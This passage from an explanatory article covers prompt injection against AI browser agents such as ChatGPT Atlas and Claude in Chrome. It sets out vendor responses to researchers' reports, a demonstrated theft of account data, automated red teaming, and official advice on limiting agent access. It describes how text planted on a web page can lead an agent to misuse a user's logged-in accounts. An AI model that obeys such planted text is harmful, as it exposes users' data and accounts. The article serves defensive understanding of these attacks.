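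OpenAI declined the Washington report because it didn't include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. That requirement is defensible, because a complete attack proves that the harm can happen and gives engineers something to test a repair against. Without it, a vendor could spend a lot of time on attacks that no one could carry out. OpenAI did repair Atlas when LayerX supplied a working attack.

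The researchers respond that someone will eventually find the injection the attack lacks. OpenAI called prompt injection an open challenge in December 2025, when it described how it was strengthening Atlas. A company that expects some injections to work knows that attackers will sometimes be able to complete the attack.

Browser makers already plan for one barrier to fail. A flaw in how Chrome separates sites is worth fixing even if the person who reports it hasn't also found a way to take over a browser process. By the same reasoning, a vendor should remove an agent's unnecessary access to other sites before anyone finds text that can trick the agent into misusing it.

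It is hard to decide which access is unnecessary, since many useful tasks involve more than one site. A report like the Washington team's is most useful when it identifies access that the user's task doesn't need, such as reading passwords that the page displays as dots. A vendor can remove that access without making the agent much less useful.

Blocking only the demonstrated attack can also leave the agent open to the next one, because the agent's access to the user's accounts stays the same. AiNews' *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection With Automated Red Teaming* describes how OpenAI tries to find new multi-step attacks with automated attackers and feeds the results into its defences. This can shorten the time an attack remains useful, but it doesn't reduce what a successful one can reach.

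### What official bodies and researchers advise

Official UK advice supports the researchers in this dispute. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre advises limiting the damage a tricked model can do. A vendor that followed this advice would want to hear about excessive access even if the report didn't demonstrate a complete attack. David C also advises organisations to keep records of the model's inputs and tool use, and to consider whether a language model suits the job if they can't accept the remaining risk.

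The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped create the Gray Swan benchmark through its AI testing centre, CAISI. The benchmark gives vendors a shared test, but a good score is not a certification of a browser agent.

Companies that give their staff an agent can apply some of this advice through the product's settings. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, for example, administrators can restrict Claude in Chrome to approved domains. If a travel department's agent can open only the railway's site and the company's expenses system, a planted instruction to visit an attacker's site should fail even if the model follows it. The restriction doesn't protect against text a stranger posts on an approved site.

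LayerX asks vendors to require confirmation before an agent reads from a logged-in account. This would have interrupted the theft in its demonstration, but it would also interrupt nearly every task involving email, and people approve many such requests out of habit. LayerX also advises users to decide what the agent needs to see and to withdraw its access afterwards, which is easier to follow. The traveller from Leeds could sign the agent in to the railway account for the booking and sign it out when the ticket arrives.

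Vendors and researchers disagree about whether ordinary users should have these agents. Anthropic says its tests make it confident enough to offer Claude in Chrome on every paid plan. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend in their paper that users avoid agentic browsers for now, but on their web page they advise caution instead. Their objection to Anthropic's extension concerned what it could do on any site, and a lower attack rate doesn't remove those abilities.
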